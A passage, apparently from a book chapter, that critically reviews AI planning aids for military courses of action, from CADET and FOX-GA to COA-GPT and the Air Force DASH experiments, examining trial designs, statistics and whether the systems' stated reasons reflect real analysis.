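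CADET also did not try to find the best plan, because its developers preferred speed and a process that officers could follow. It had one procedure for expanding each kind of task and, with minor exceptions, never went back to try something else. The developers considered game theory but rejected it partly because a game-theoretic program would devise its own strategy, whereas CADET had to carry out the commander's. They rejected another planner partly because officers might not understand how it chose its countermoves.

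Officers could watch the program expand the plan about ten tasks at a time. They typically did this only a few times and, once they trusted the program, had it expand the whole plan at once.

### Leaving conflicts for the officer to settle

Sometimes the tasks in a plan conflict. Combining plans A and B, for example, might require the same engineers at both crossings at once. Many planning programs would discard such a schedule and search for another, but CADET finished the plan and highlighted the conflict.

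The developers had found that officers often knew ways around such a problem that were not in the program's rules. An officer who could see the whole plan might also say, "I am willing to accept this risk in this particular situation." In other cases, the conflict showed that the original COA needed changing, which was the commander's job.

Ground, Kott and Budd (2016), in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, list over-committed units, unused units and out-of-range support among the common errors of manual planning. A program can catch all three by calculation. The planning software also caught an error in drone schedules, where officers who wanted continuous coverage of a target generally ignored the time needed for refueling and maintenance.

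CADET's loss estimates were harder to check. The developers started with a formula by Trevor Dupuy, an analyst of historical battles, but its results did not match what officers expected. They therefore changed the equations and coefficients to fit the judgment of panels of serving and retired officers. In the version they published, the attacker's losses are proportional to

(defender's strength, adjusted for terrain and posture ÷ attacker's strength)^0.41

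Doubling the attacker's strength divides its estimated losses by 2^0.41, or about 1.33, which cuts them by about a quarter. The adjustment made the estimates more acceptable to officers, but the officers could have been wrong about real battles.

### A blind comparison with staff plans

To compare CADET with human staffs, the developers collected five brigade attacks from Army exercises, each with its original sketch and the synchronization matrix that the staff had written by hand. They ran CADET on the same five courses of action, and a retired Army officer edited the results, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3 percent of the entries.

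The developers then made a disguised copy of every matrix without changing its content. In the copies of the staffs' matrices, they standardized the terms and corrected the spelling to make them look machine-made. In the copies of CADET's, they added spelling errors and inconsistent abbreviations to make them look human. This gave them four versions of each of the five scenarios, or 20 packages.

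Nine Army and Marine officers, mostly on active duty, graded four packages each without being told how they were produced. They graded each plan on correctness and feasibility, on completeness, and on how it compared with typical Army work. The instructions defined a grade of 5 as typical quality.

CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues call the difference insignificant and conclude that CADET saved time without loss of quality. The trial was too small to support that conclusion. Nine judges graded four packages each, for a total of 36 gradings, or about 18 for each side. With that much scatter, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 points, so CADET's plans could have been a full point better or worse than the staffs'.

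Kott and colleagues also give the averages for the undisguised versions, where CADET led 4.4 to 3.9. If the disguised and undisguised versions counted equally in the overall averages, the two missing averages for the disguised versions can be calculated.

| | Tidy, machine-like style | Untidy, human style |
|---|---|---|
| Staff plans | about 4.9 | 3.9 |
| CADET plans | 4.4 | about 4.0 |

The staffs did better than CADET when both sets of plans looked tidy, and about as well when both looked untidy. CADET's lead in the undisguised comparison may therefore have come from neater presentation, although all these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

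The judges also shared a background with the officers whose knowledge went into CADET's rules. They could recognize a plan that followed doctrine, but nobody played the plans against an enemy trying to win. None of the three grades covered the reasons behind a plan, so a judge could give plan A full marks without learning why the column leaves at 0300 or which report should make the commander switch to the ford.

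### How much time CADET saved

Each CADET plan took less than two minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of review and editing, or roughly 0.4 person-hours. The developers had no record of how long the staffs had worked, but people who knew similar exercises estimated that the job took four or five officers three to four hours, or about 16 person-hours. By these figures, CADET reduced the person-hours by a factor of about 40, although Kott and colleagues write of "almost two orders of magnitude", which would be a factor close to 100.

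Even the factor of 40 excludes the time needed to enter the sketch and statement, which the developers left out because they expected future headquarters to receive both in digital form. If one officer took an hour to enter the data, the total would rise to 1.4 person-hours and the factor would fall to about 11.

A commander waiting for a plan also cares more about elapsed time than person-hours. CADET took about 22 minutes, against three to four hours for a human staff, making it roughly ten times faster. With CADET, the brigade at the river could test its three plans against both enemy plans in a little over two hours, plus data entry, instead of six to nine hours with manual wargames. The brigade could use the extra time to look at enemy moves it had skipped, such as the demolition of the bridge.

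### Officers use the program at Fort Leavenworth

In a separate trial, officers used the software. The Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory, which later tried Schmitt and Klein's planning method, combined CADET with tools for drawing a sketch and writing a statement in restricted English. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) reported the results, and a journal article, *Incorporating AI into military decision making*, followed in 2003.

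Eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part for three days. They received four hours of training, and the researchers then split them into two groups of four with roughly equal skills. On the second day, one group planned a brigade operation by hand while the other used the software. On the third day, they swapped methods and planned a similar operation. Each group had to produce three courses of action and a synchronization matrix for the one it thought best. Kott and colleagues later described two teams of eight, but the 2002 paper reports eight officers in all.

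The two methods produced plans with roughly the same estimated losses and time to complete the mission. The officers using the software changed only 10 to 15 percent of the entries in CADET's matrix. Rasch and colleagues took this as a sign that the officers agreed with the rest. They said the software could shorten COA analysis by several hours, but that entering the sketch might take as long as drawing it by hand. They did not claim statistical significance, because there were few runs and the officers had gained experience by the time they swapped.

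Some officers had feared that software would make plans more predictable to the enemy. Rasch and colleagues found no evidence of this and wrote that the experiment had dispelled the concern. That conclusion is too strong, because the officers invented the COAs themselves and the software had little chance to make the main idea predictable. Testing whether the details were predictable would have required an opponent who studied several of CADET's plans and tried to guess the next one.

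### Why the officers struggled with the matrix

The most useful finding, which the developers had not expected, was that officers had difficulty understanding CADET's synchronization matrix, even though it used the format they knew from their own work. Rasch and colleagues suggested that a matrix may work well only as shorthand for one's own thinking, and that it is much less useful for presenting someone else's reasoning, including a computer's.

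In the matrix for plan A, one cell reads "0415: continue, or take the branch to the ford." Those few words are enough to remind the officers who wargamed the plan of the wrecks on the embankment, the two battalions at the crossroads and the calculation that led to 0415. An officer who was not there sees only a time and two options, so a program that prints the same cell gives that officer a conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

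The size of the matrices was another possible cause. CADET filled in far more detail than a staff would, and some judges in the blind trial strongly disliked this, apparently because they thought officers had wasted their time on it. Neither trial separated the two causes, which could have been done by giving officers a short matrix from another staff. Hiding some rows would make the matrix easier to understand if the problem was its size, but not if the problem was missing reasons. Rasch and colleagues recommended animating the plan on a map, which would show when units move but not why.

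The difficulty also makes the low rate of editing harder to interpret. Officers who can't follow a matrix may leave an entry alone because they agree with it or because they can't tell whether it is wrong. The researchers could have checked by planting a few errors and counting how many the officers found.

### Breeding plans that differ

CADET needed a person to supply the COA. FOX-GA produced COAs itself, using a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection. Hayes and Schlabach, in *FOX-GA*, explain that it stored each plan as a string of 36 ones and zeros. The string recorded choices such as which units took which route and how the brigade used its reserve, and allowed about 45 billion valid plans. The search began with random plans and then repeated four steps:

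1. It paired plans at random, cut both strings at the same point and swapped the ends, which made two new plans. It also made occasional random changes.
2. It played each new plan against six fixed enemy plans in a simple wargame.
3. It averaged the six results into one score, based on the strength left on each side and, if the user wished, the ground gained or lost.
4. From each pair of old plans and their two offspring, it kept the best plan and the next best one of a different type.

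Without the last rule, a genetic algorithm's population tends to fill with copies of one good plan. Some algorithms determine automatically which solutions count as different, but Hayes and Schlabach worried that officers would not recognize the distinctions. So they classified plans as officers do, by how each distributes its units among the routes. This way, the search also applies the screening test of distinguishability, since a delayed copy of plan A would count as the same type.

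FOX-GA could evaluate 3,000 plans a minute and gave its best results after 200 to 300 generations. It then showed the user 10 to 20 plans, from which the staff would choose three to five to develop.

Hayes and Schlabach expected the average score to favor plans that held up against many enemy actions, but a plan can average well and still do very badly against one of them. A plan that scores 0.8 against five enemy plans and 0.1 against the sixth averages 0.68, so it would rank above a plan that scores 0.65 against all six. At the river, attacking north and attacking south would both average 0.55, and the score would not show that the choice depends on where the reserve goes.

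Hayes and Schlabach compared FOX-GA with two simpler search methods that used the same wargame and scoring. Purely random search did much worse. A method that improved random plans step by step found plans of 45 types, compared with 23 for FOX-GA, but FOX-GA's plans were better within any given type. The test showed that FOX-GA was good at finding plans with high scores in its own wargame, which covered a single scenario, but not whether those plans would beat an enemy. Hayes and Schlabach called early demonstrations for military users promising and had scheduled a detailed user evaluation for the summer of 1998.

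DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later joined FOX-GA to CADET, so that one program proposed the COAs and the other filled in the details.

### When a good score hides a bad plan

FOX-GA's results depended on the enemy plans it received. A companion program, Weasel, listed the enemy plans that fitted the available intelligence and a set of assumptions. Analysts could switch off some assumptions, such as the rule that the enemy covers every route. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder (*Weasel*) had seen even experts overlook relevant enemy plans because they forgot to question an assumption. But Weasel helped only with likely enemy plans, so analysts still had to think of the most dangerous ones.

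Hayes and colleagues also worried that users would rely too much on such programs. They cite an earlier experiment with software that planned routes for commercial jets. On average it improved people's choices, but it sometimes recommended routes that used the least fuel and were riskier than necessary by the standards of human planners. Some people then did worse with the software than they would have alone. This effect seemed weaker when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's answer.

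Hayes and colleagues designed Weasel's evaluation partly to test whether the same was true of military planning. If it is, the brigade's staff should sketch its own plans before looking at the program's. The researchers who ran the flight experiment had also suggested, without testing the idea, that a program could avoid some of the harm by criticizing people's plans instead of proposing its own.

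### Criticism that states its grounds

Disciple-COA, built at George Mason University, took the sketch and statement of a course of action and looked for strengths and weaknesses under the Army's nine principles of war, which include surprise, security and simplicity, and its five tenets of operations. In *Disciple-COA*, Boicu, Tecuci and colleagues give the example of a plan that was weak on security because no unit had the task of destroying an enemy reconnaissance unit.

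The program reached such a verdict through a series of checks. In one case, it found an enemy reconnaissance unit and identified the unit and what it was doing. It then checked whether the plan destroyed that unit, found that it did not, and reported a weakness. Because the reasons it gave were the steps that led to the verdict, an officer who disagreed could point to the step that was wrong.

With a suitable rule, the program could have criticized the first version of plan A, in which nobody dealt with the observer on the hill. That criticism would have disappeared once the staff sent a company to take the hill. But someone would first have had to enter the observer as an enemy unit. In the wargame, the brigade learned of the danger only because the intelligence officer thought to place an observer there.

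Officers taught Disciple-COA by example. They worked through a case and helped the program identify which facts mattered, and it turned the case into a general rule that could be corrected using later cases. In July 1999, DARPA had experts grade Disciple-COA and three other critiquing programs. Correctness counted for 50 percent of the score and justification for 30 percent. The rest was for clarity to a non-expert and for naming sources, with extra credit for suggesting improvements. The judges of CADET, by contrast, graded results but not reasons.

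| Program | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Disciple-COA | 114.7% | 82.0% |
| ISI-Expect | 63.7% | 76.0% |
| ISI-Loom | 70.2% | 57.5% |
| Teknowledge/Cycorp | 56.8% | 62.6% |

Recall is a program's total score divided by the number of model answers the evaluators had prepared. It can exceed 100 percent because programs also earned points for correct criticisms that the evaluators had not listed. "Precision" divides the same score by the number of all correct answers, including those not on the evaluators' list. Neither figure counts false criticisms in its denominator, although these would waste the time of a commander with six hours to plan.

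Disciple-COA had the best results of the programs tested, but no human staff took the same test. The comparison between programs was not entirely even, because each team had built its program to solve a different part of the problem. For the harder plans, the teams also saw the model answers and could fix their programs before answering again.

A month later, four officers with no experience of building such systems each taught a copy of Disciple-COA at Fort Leavenworth. They took an average of 101 minutes to teach it the principle of the offensive and 72 minutes to teach it the principle of security. The program then correctly identified 17 strengths and weaknesses in the same three plans the officers had used to teach it. The researchers had also given the officers worked examples to follow. The experiment therefore showed that officers could enter their reasoning quickly, but not that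 the program could apply it to a new plan.

A list of criticisms also does not tell the commander which plan to choose. If plan A is weak on security and plan B is weak on surprise, somebody still has to decide which weakness matters more in the current situation.

### Later work

In *A knowledge acquisition tool for course of action analysis*, Barker, Blythe and colleagues (2003) had military experts evaluate another program for criticizing courses of action, but left a version for use in operations to future work. According to Tecuci's *Development and Deployment of a Disciple Agent for Center of Gravity Analysis*, students in several U.S. Army War College courses used a later Disciple program to analyze centers of gravity, the sources of strength on which each side in a war depends.

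Comparisons with human planners have resumed with newer AI. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that the best of several tools produced COAs faster and with fewer errors than military professionals. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the Army's staff college that used language models in the staff wargame, the step that CADET automated with rules.

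## Courses of action from learning agents and language models

CADET and FOX-GA used rules and scores that their developers wrote by hand. Newer planning programs learn more of their behavior, either from practice or from text. A reinforcement-learning agent plays a simulated battle many times until it finds orders that score well, but it gives the commander no reasons for them. A language model, trained on a vast amount of writing, produces a plan the way it produces any other text. It gives many reasons for the plan, but they may not be based on any analysis.

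### What a trained agent produces

An agent in a combat simulation repeatedly receives a description of the battlefield, gives an order, and earns or loses points for what happens next. Training makes the agent more likely to give orders that led to more points. The result is a policy, which turns any description of the battlefield into an order.

The Army Research Laboratory tried such agents in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. In the TigerClaw scenario, which resembles the brigade's problem, a task force of 16 units has to cross a river by bridge, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes the best of the earlier agents, which learned from a series of exercises that the software built around a single human demonstration. It needed 112,000 simulated battles of training, after which it controlled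 each unit separately and sent orders throughout each battle.

An officer watching this agent would see units move, stop and fire. The agent's output doesn't specify who does what and why, or identify a main effort or reserve. The brigade couldn't get the agent's 0415 order at midnight, because that order depends on what the battlefield looks like at 0415.

*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a Marine officer's dissertation at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes agents organized more like an army, in a hierarchy of commander, manager and operator. The upper levels assign areas of the map to the levels below. These assignments are easier to brief than a stream of single moves because they resemble orders such as "Second Battalion takes the high ground," but they still leave out the purpose. The full hierarchy did not perform better in its first tests. Black had more success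 with a simpler mixture, in which a learning agent made the high-level decisions and scripted agents carried them out.

### Writing a policy down as a plan

A staff would need more than the policy. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the same Army laboratory, describes a future planning system that would present its proposals in words, on annotated maps or as trees of possible outcomes. The system would also provide synchronization matrices, branches, and success probabilities with estimates of their uncertainty, taking possible enemy plans into account. The paper illustrates the system with fictional soldiers who use it, and reports no trial.

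A developer could get some of this from a policy by running it many times and studying what it does. The main steps would be:

1. Run the policy against each enemy plan and log every order.
2. Group the runs by features that matter to a commander, such as the crossing site and the use of the reserve.
3. Turn the most common group into a statement, a sketch and a synchronization matrix.
4. Find the moments at which similar runs part ways, and work out what differed. These are candidates for decision points.
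5. Forbid the main choice, such as the northern road, and train again to get an alternative.
6. Play the written plan in the simulator, because it is no longer the policy.

The fourth and sixth steps are the hardest. Suppose the brigade runs a policy through 1,000 simulated nights, and wrecks block the embankment at 0415 on 240 of them. On 150 of those nights, the enemy reserve has started north, and the policy sends two battalions to the ford 141 times. On the other 90, the reserve has not moved, and the policy sends them there 9 times. An officer could summarize this as "If the reserve has started north and wrecks still block the embankment, then go to the ford," which is the branch the staff found in its own wargame.

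The summary matches the policy on 222 of the 240 nights, or about 93 percent. On the other 18, the policy did something else, perhaps because of a detail that the rule leaves out, such as the depth of the water. The policy's success rate therefore doesn't apply to the written rule. If the policy opens a crossing on 60 percent of nights and the written rule on 55 percent, choosing the rule lowers the success rate by five percentage points but gives people a plan they can brief, question and remember.

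Automating the paperwork may also weaken understanding and trust. McDowell and colleagues suggest that armies repeat orders, restate concepts and think in groups partly to build both, and that new technology often replaces these habits. Officers had trouble with CADET's matrices even though the format was familiar. A matrix extracted from 1,000 simulated nights would be as new to its users as CADET's matrices were to those officers.

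### How COA-GPT makes a plan

The laboratory next had a language model write the plan. COA-GPT, a program by Goecks and Waytowich, sends a request to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, or to a related model when the request includes an image. The request contains the mission, a description of the terrain, a little doctrine, any planning assumptions the staff adds, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its exact position.

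The model returns a name for the plan, an overview and one order for each friendly unit. Each order is either to move to a point on the map, fighting whatever the unit meets, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The software draws the plan on a map. The user can then comment in ordinary language, and the model revises the plan in response. The process takes seconds, or a few minutes if the user comments.

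COA-GPT simulates the final plan and reports the results only after the commander approves it. The military decision-making process puts the wargame before the decision so that the results can inform the choice. A commander who followed COA-GPT's sequence would choose plan A before learning about the shelling on the embankment.

### The test in StarCraft II

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in the TigerClaw scenario. For each version of the program, they generated five plans and simulated each plan ten times. They compared the outcomes with published figures for the reinforcement-learning agents and with the results of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

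Some versions of COA-GPT received the same two human comments every time. The first was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout unit to one of the bridges and to split the other ground units into two groups that would advance on the enemy's artillery. These comments already contain much of a plan, so any improvement from them is partly the researchers' work.

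The score rose by 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat back over a bridge.

Without feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT had a higher average score than every reinforcement-learning agent. The version that also received an image did about as well as the agents before feedback and better after it. Feedback also made the scores more consistent. The best version's average was 3.4 percent below the human expert's.

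Each average comes from 50 simulated battles, but the game is mostly deterministic, and Goecks and Waytowich attribute the variation to differences between the plans. The effective sample size is therefore closer to five than to 50, so small differences in the averages are hard to interpret.

COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the agents or the expert. A likely cause, as Goecks and Waytowich suggest, is that its units followed a single order throughout the battle, while the agents and the expert could keep changing their orders. The expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units. This is some evidence that fixing a plan in advance worsens results, although a staff's plan would include branches and COA-GPT's plans had none.

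It also means the experiment didn't compare two planners. The expert reacted to events with a mouse and keyboard, and nobody asked for a written plan beforehand. An expert who had to commit every unit at the start might have scored well below or well above COA-GPT.

The scripted enemy was also easier to fight than a real one. It moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came within range, while its one aviation unit flew a set patrol. In the river example, the equivalent would be a reserve that never moves from a position the brigade already knows. The choice between plans A and B depends on where the reserve goes, so such a test would leave out the hardest part of the problem. Goecks and Waytowich plan to replace the scripted enemy with one that has its own intentions.

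### What the score leaves out

Very different battles can receive the same TigerClaw score. If all 16 friendly units cross, destroy ten enemy units and lose ten of their own, the score is 160 + 100 − 100 = 160. If all 16 cross and neither side loses a unit, the score is also 160. The published rules list no separate points for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, criticizes such measures more broadly. He compares COA-GPT's count of enemy losses with the body counts that American commanders reported in Vietnam. Units there exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and the totals were a poor measure of the enemy's will to keep fighting. He cites a later study in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

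Gallitelli argues that a planner judged by enemy losses may pass over a maneuver that avoids unnecessary fighting. COA-GPT's measures also leave out morale, the civilian population, and the confusion and bad luck that the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction. Gallitelli worries most that precise scores can give a staff an illusion of control and lead it to underestimate whatever nobody measured.

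This criticism applies more directly to a reinforcement-learning agent than to COA-GPT. Training pushes an agent toward whatever earns points, so a badly designed score produces bad behavior. GPT-4, which wrote COA-GPT's plans, was not trained on the TigerClaw score, so doubling the penalty for friendly losses would have changed the plans' grades but not the plans themselves. With COA-GPT, the danger lies in how people use the grades, for example if a staff keeps revising a plan until its score rises.

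Gallitelli considers numbers indispensable for matching forces to tasks. He also sees advantages in COA-GPT, including its speed and the number of alternatives it could produce. He is too generous about its use of doctrine, which he says keeps the plans in line with standard principles. The published excerpt of that doctrine is a short paragraph that mostly lists the names of maneuvers and tasks, and including a term such as "envelopment" doesn't ensure that the model will plan one well.

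### COA-GPT at Project Convergence

COA-GPT was still experimental in the summer of 2026, when the Army included it in Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise for testing new technology at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) calls the program a testbed and describes several changes since the 2024 paper. Leaders can now draw on a shared map to show the software what they want, and researchers can swap its components without rebuilding the rest. The drawing tool addresses the problem of making a commander's intent clear to machines across a scattered team, which the program's manager, Amar Marathe, describes as a major scientific hurdle.

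The Army published this account on 24 July, five days before the exercise ended, and it contains no results. According to the account, COA-GPT could cut planning from hours or days to seconds. It may write a plan that quickly, but the brigade at the river would still have to check the ford. The laboratory's next questions include how such software changes the work of a planning staff and which skills planners will need.

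### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams get about two weeks to build planning tools. The Air Force then compares the tools' output with the work of its own personnel. The first sprint took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who worked on the series, says in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that the tools in that sprint cut the average decision time by a factor of seven.

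The next two experiments produced the following figures.

| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose weapons for targets | Build courses of action across air, space, cyber and other domains |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by machines | About 8 seconds for ten plans | Under a minute |
| Valid plans from people | Not reported | 48 percent |
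| Valid plans from machines | "On par" with people; one tool 70 percent | 97 percent for the best tool |

The accounts of DASH 2 differ in tone. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) emphasizes that the tools were as accurate as people. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that not all the machines' plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Both could be true, since people make mistakes too.

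Subtle mistakes matter more when there are many plans to check. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be wrong, and someone would have to find them. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that these tools also ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. This shortens the list, but an officer would still need to know why the first plan ranked above the second.

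In DASH 3, six companies and one Air Force team supplied the tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The headline result, 97 percent against 48, comes from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, written for the public affairs office of the wing that hosted the experiment. A plan counted toward these percentages if it was "viable and tactically valid". Henley doesn't identify the judges or describe their test, and Breaking Defense says only that the Air Force evaluated the plans.

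The choice of test matters because a plan can be tested in several ways. A computer could check whether each aircraft has enough fuel, experienced officers could give their opinion, or someone could play the plan against an opponent. At the river, plan B would pass any check of distances and speeds but could still fail if the enemy reserve went south. Only playing it against an opponent would be likely to show this.

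The comparison also sets the best tool against people in general. If seven tools each produced 30 plans, and every plan had an 80 percent chance of being valid, the best tool would typically score about 90 percent by luck alone. That advantage of about 10 points is too small to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but results for all seven tools would make the comparison fairer.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave Breaking Defense other reasons for caution. The organizers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under pressure. Most knew air operations best, and one had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. They also had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, which the software could store in full. The company behind the 97 percent figure had prepared this material for its tool by cleaning up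 the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. A headquarters would have to repeat that work for each new operation, and the published times don't appear to include it.

DASH 3 did not fully simulate weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH 2. People announced its effects themselves, such as the closure of an airfield. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making that type of mistake.

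Frost expects people and machines together to outperform either alone. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH 3 participant, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good start. The joint result therefore matters most to a staff, but Henley's figures cover only the machines' plans and the people's plans, not plans they made together. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating a course of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan a force can carry out.

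In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger version of these experiments. Ohlund said afterwards that early trends again showed faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). A member of the Space Force led the crew in the latest DASH, which Henley (2026) described in September. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that officials presented it largely as a test of how to buy and connect software quickly. They also collected data on workload, which is relevant to whether officers have any attention left to check a plan.

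### What a fluent plan does to a staff

Experiments at the Army War College suggest that officers may not use that attention well. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame in which one team could use Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organizers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier games, but the team asked it for solutions as soon as the rules allowed.

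Donovan's first plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The team built on it for half an hour before noticing. Even then, one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

CADET would have highlighted a similar mistake, such as a plan that uses the same engineers at both crossings at once. A language model can describe such a plan confidently, and a reader who finds nothing wrong with the sentences may not check whether there are enough engineers for both crossings.

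Wilcox and Metcalf draw a second lesson from a crisis exercise earlier that month, in which students had to respond to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students' proposals nor Donovan's output mentioned Taiwan. They conclude that such models can't reason about situations without precedent. The exercise doesn't support so strong a claim, because the scenario didn't mention Taiwan and the students overlooked it too. It does show that a staff can't rely on the software to fill gaps in its own analysis.

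Wilcox and Metcalf watched a few groups and call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might have stayed within the resource limits. But a better model wouldn't necessarily end the team's deference, and might increase it. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners see models fail during training and think a problem through before asking the software.

### A full matrix with nothing behind it

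If an officer asks a language model to compare three plans on five criteria, the model will return fifteen ranks, three totals and a recommendation. In the river example, the staff gave plan A a rank of 2 for losses based on its wargame results. A language model can produce the same rank without running a wargame or calculating anything, because decision matrices have a number in that cell.

Human staffs can invent ranks too, and those that add throwaway plans probably do. But inventing fifteen believable ranks takes a person some effort, and other officers may ask where they came from. A model can produce them in seconds, with a sentence justifying each, so a full matrix is no longer a sign that anyone has compared the plans.

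COA-GPT's instructions require the model to begin with an overview explaining why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, and then to write the orders to the units. Because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, it describes the plan as feasible before it has written any orders and before anyone has run a simulation.

In the published test, the researchers also asked for only one plan at a time. The instructions still required the model to explain how that plan differed significantly from the others, although it had no other plans to compare. The remaining screening criterion, completeness, required only that every unit have an order, so a plan for the river could meet it without anyone clearing the mines.

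The overviews may have been accurate anyway. Goecks and Waytowich measured how well the orders worked in simulated battles but did not grade the written reasons. DASH 2 measured speed, quantity and quality. Neither experiment tested whether the reasons a tool gave had determined its recommendation.

Gallitelli cites an experiment in which a researcher asked two chatbots for references on a topic. Eight of ten from ChatGPT 3.5 were wrong, as were six of ten from Google's Bard. Both models are old and the sample is tiny, but the wrong references had the form of real ones, just as an invented rank looks like any other rank.

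Checking for false statements doesn't solve the problem, because a matrix could describe the bridge, the ford and the enemy reserve correctly and still contain ranks that came from no comparison. The organizers of DASH 3 watched for hallucinations, in which a model makes up facts, and saw none. Giving a model verified data to work from, as they did, is a good way to prevent hallucinations.

A staff could test the ranks like any other stated reason, by changing an input and asking the model again. With plan C removed from the river table, swapping the simplicity ranks of plans A and B makes A the winner. If the model still recommends B and gives a new reason, the ranks did not determine its recommendation.

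The staff could also edit the data behind the matrix, for example by changing plan A's losses from 20 vehicles to 5, and ask for a new table. Plan A should now rank first on losses. If it still ranks second, the model didn't get that rank from the figures. A model that passes both tests has at least used the numbers it was given, although those numbers may be wrong.

Filling the table from stored results would be safer still. COA-GPT already includes a simulator, which could test several plans against several enemy plans before the commander chooses. The language model would then only translate between the commander and the simulator.

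Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a similar division of labor. In their South Korean design, a language model reads the higher headquarters' order and picks out the tasks. Other software generates plans, and a trained wargaming model estimates each plan's losses and chance of success. The system "should provide clear justifications" for how it derived each outcome, show the phase in which a plan gains or loses its advantage, and point out what may need to change.

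A commander may not be able to follow how the system derived an outcome, so it is more useful for the system to report the phase in which a plan gets into trouble. An officer can use a map to examine a claim such as "Plan A runs into difficulty between 0400 and 0415, on the embankment."

The proposal tests the friendly plans only against the most likely enemy plan, a weakness that explanation would not fix. In the river example, the system would report and clearly justify how well an attack in the south does with the enemy reserve in the north, but it would never calculate how much worse the attack does if the reserve goes south. Park and colleagues have also not built or tested the whole system, so it is unknown whether its justifications would satisfy a commander.

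### What each system supplies

None of these systems supplies all seven items that a machine recommendation needs. The table covers the StarCraft II agents and COA-GPT as Goecks and Waytowich described them in 2024, the DASH tools of 2025, and the design by Park and colleagues. The entries for that design are proposals. The table omits Donovan because Wilcox and Metcalf describe how a team used Donovan's plan but say little about what the plan contained.

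| Item | StarCraft II agents | COA-GPT | DASH tools | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real alternatives | No, one policy | Possible, but the test asked for one plan at a time | Many plans; how much they differ is not reported | Several plans |
| Results on each criterion, with ranges | Score and losses, with their spread | Score and losses, with their spread, after approval | Not reported | Chance of success, losses and reliability |
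| An answer to "why not plan B?" | Not reported | Not reported | A ranking in DASH 2; reasons not reported | Strengths and weaknesses of each plan |
| Enemy responses considered | One scripted defense | One scripted defense | Not reported | The most likely enemy plan |
| Assumptions, and the point at which the advice changes | Not reported | The staff can enter assumptions; the point of change is not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
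| Decision points and branches | The agent reacts to events, but nothing is written down | None; units keep their first order unless someone issues a new plan | Not reported | Not reported |
| A record of the model, the data and what was left out | Training and simulator described | Model version, instructions and simulator described | Not reported | Not reported |
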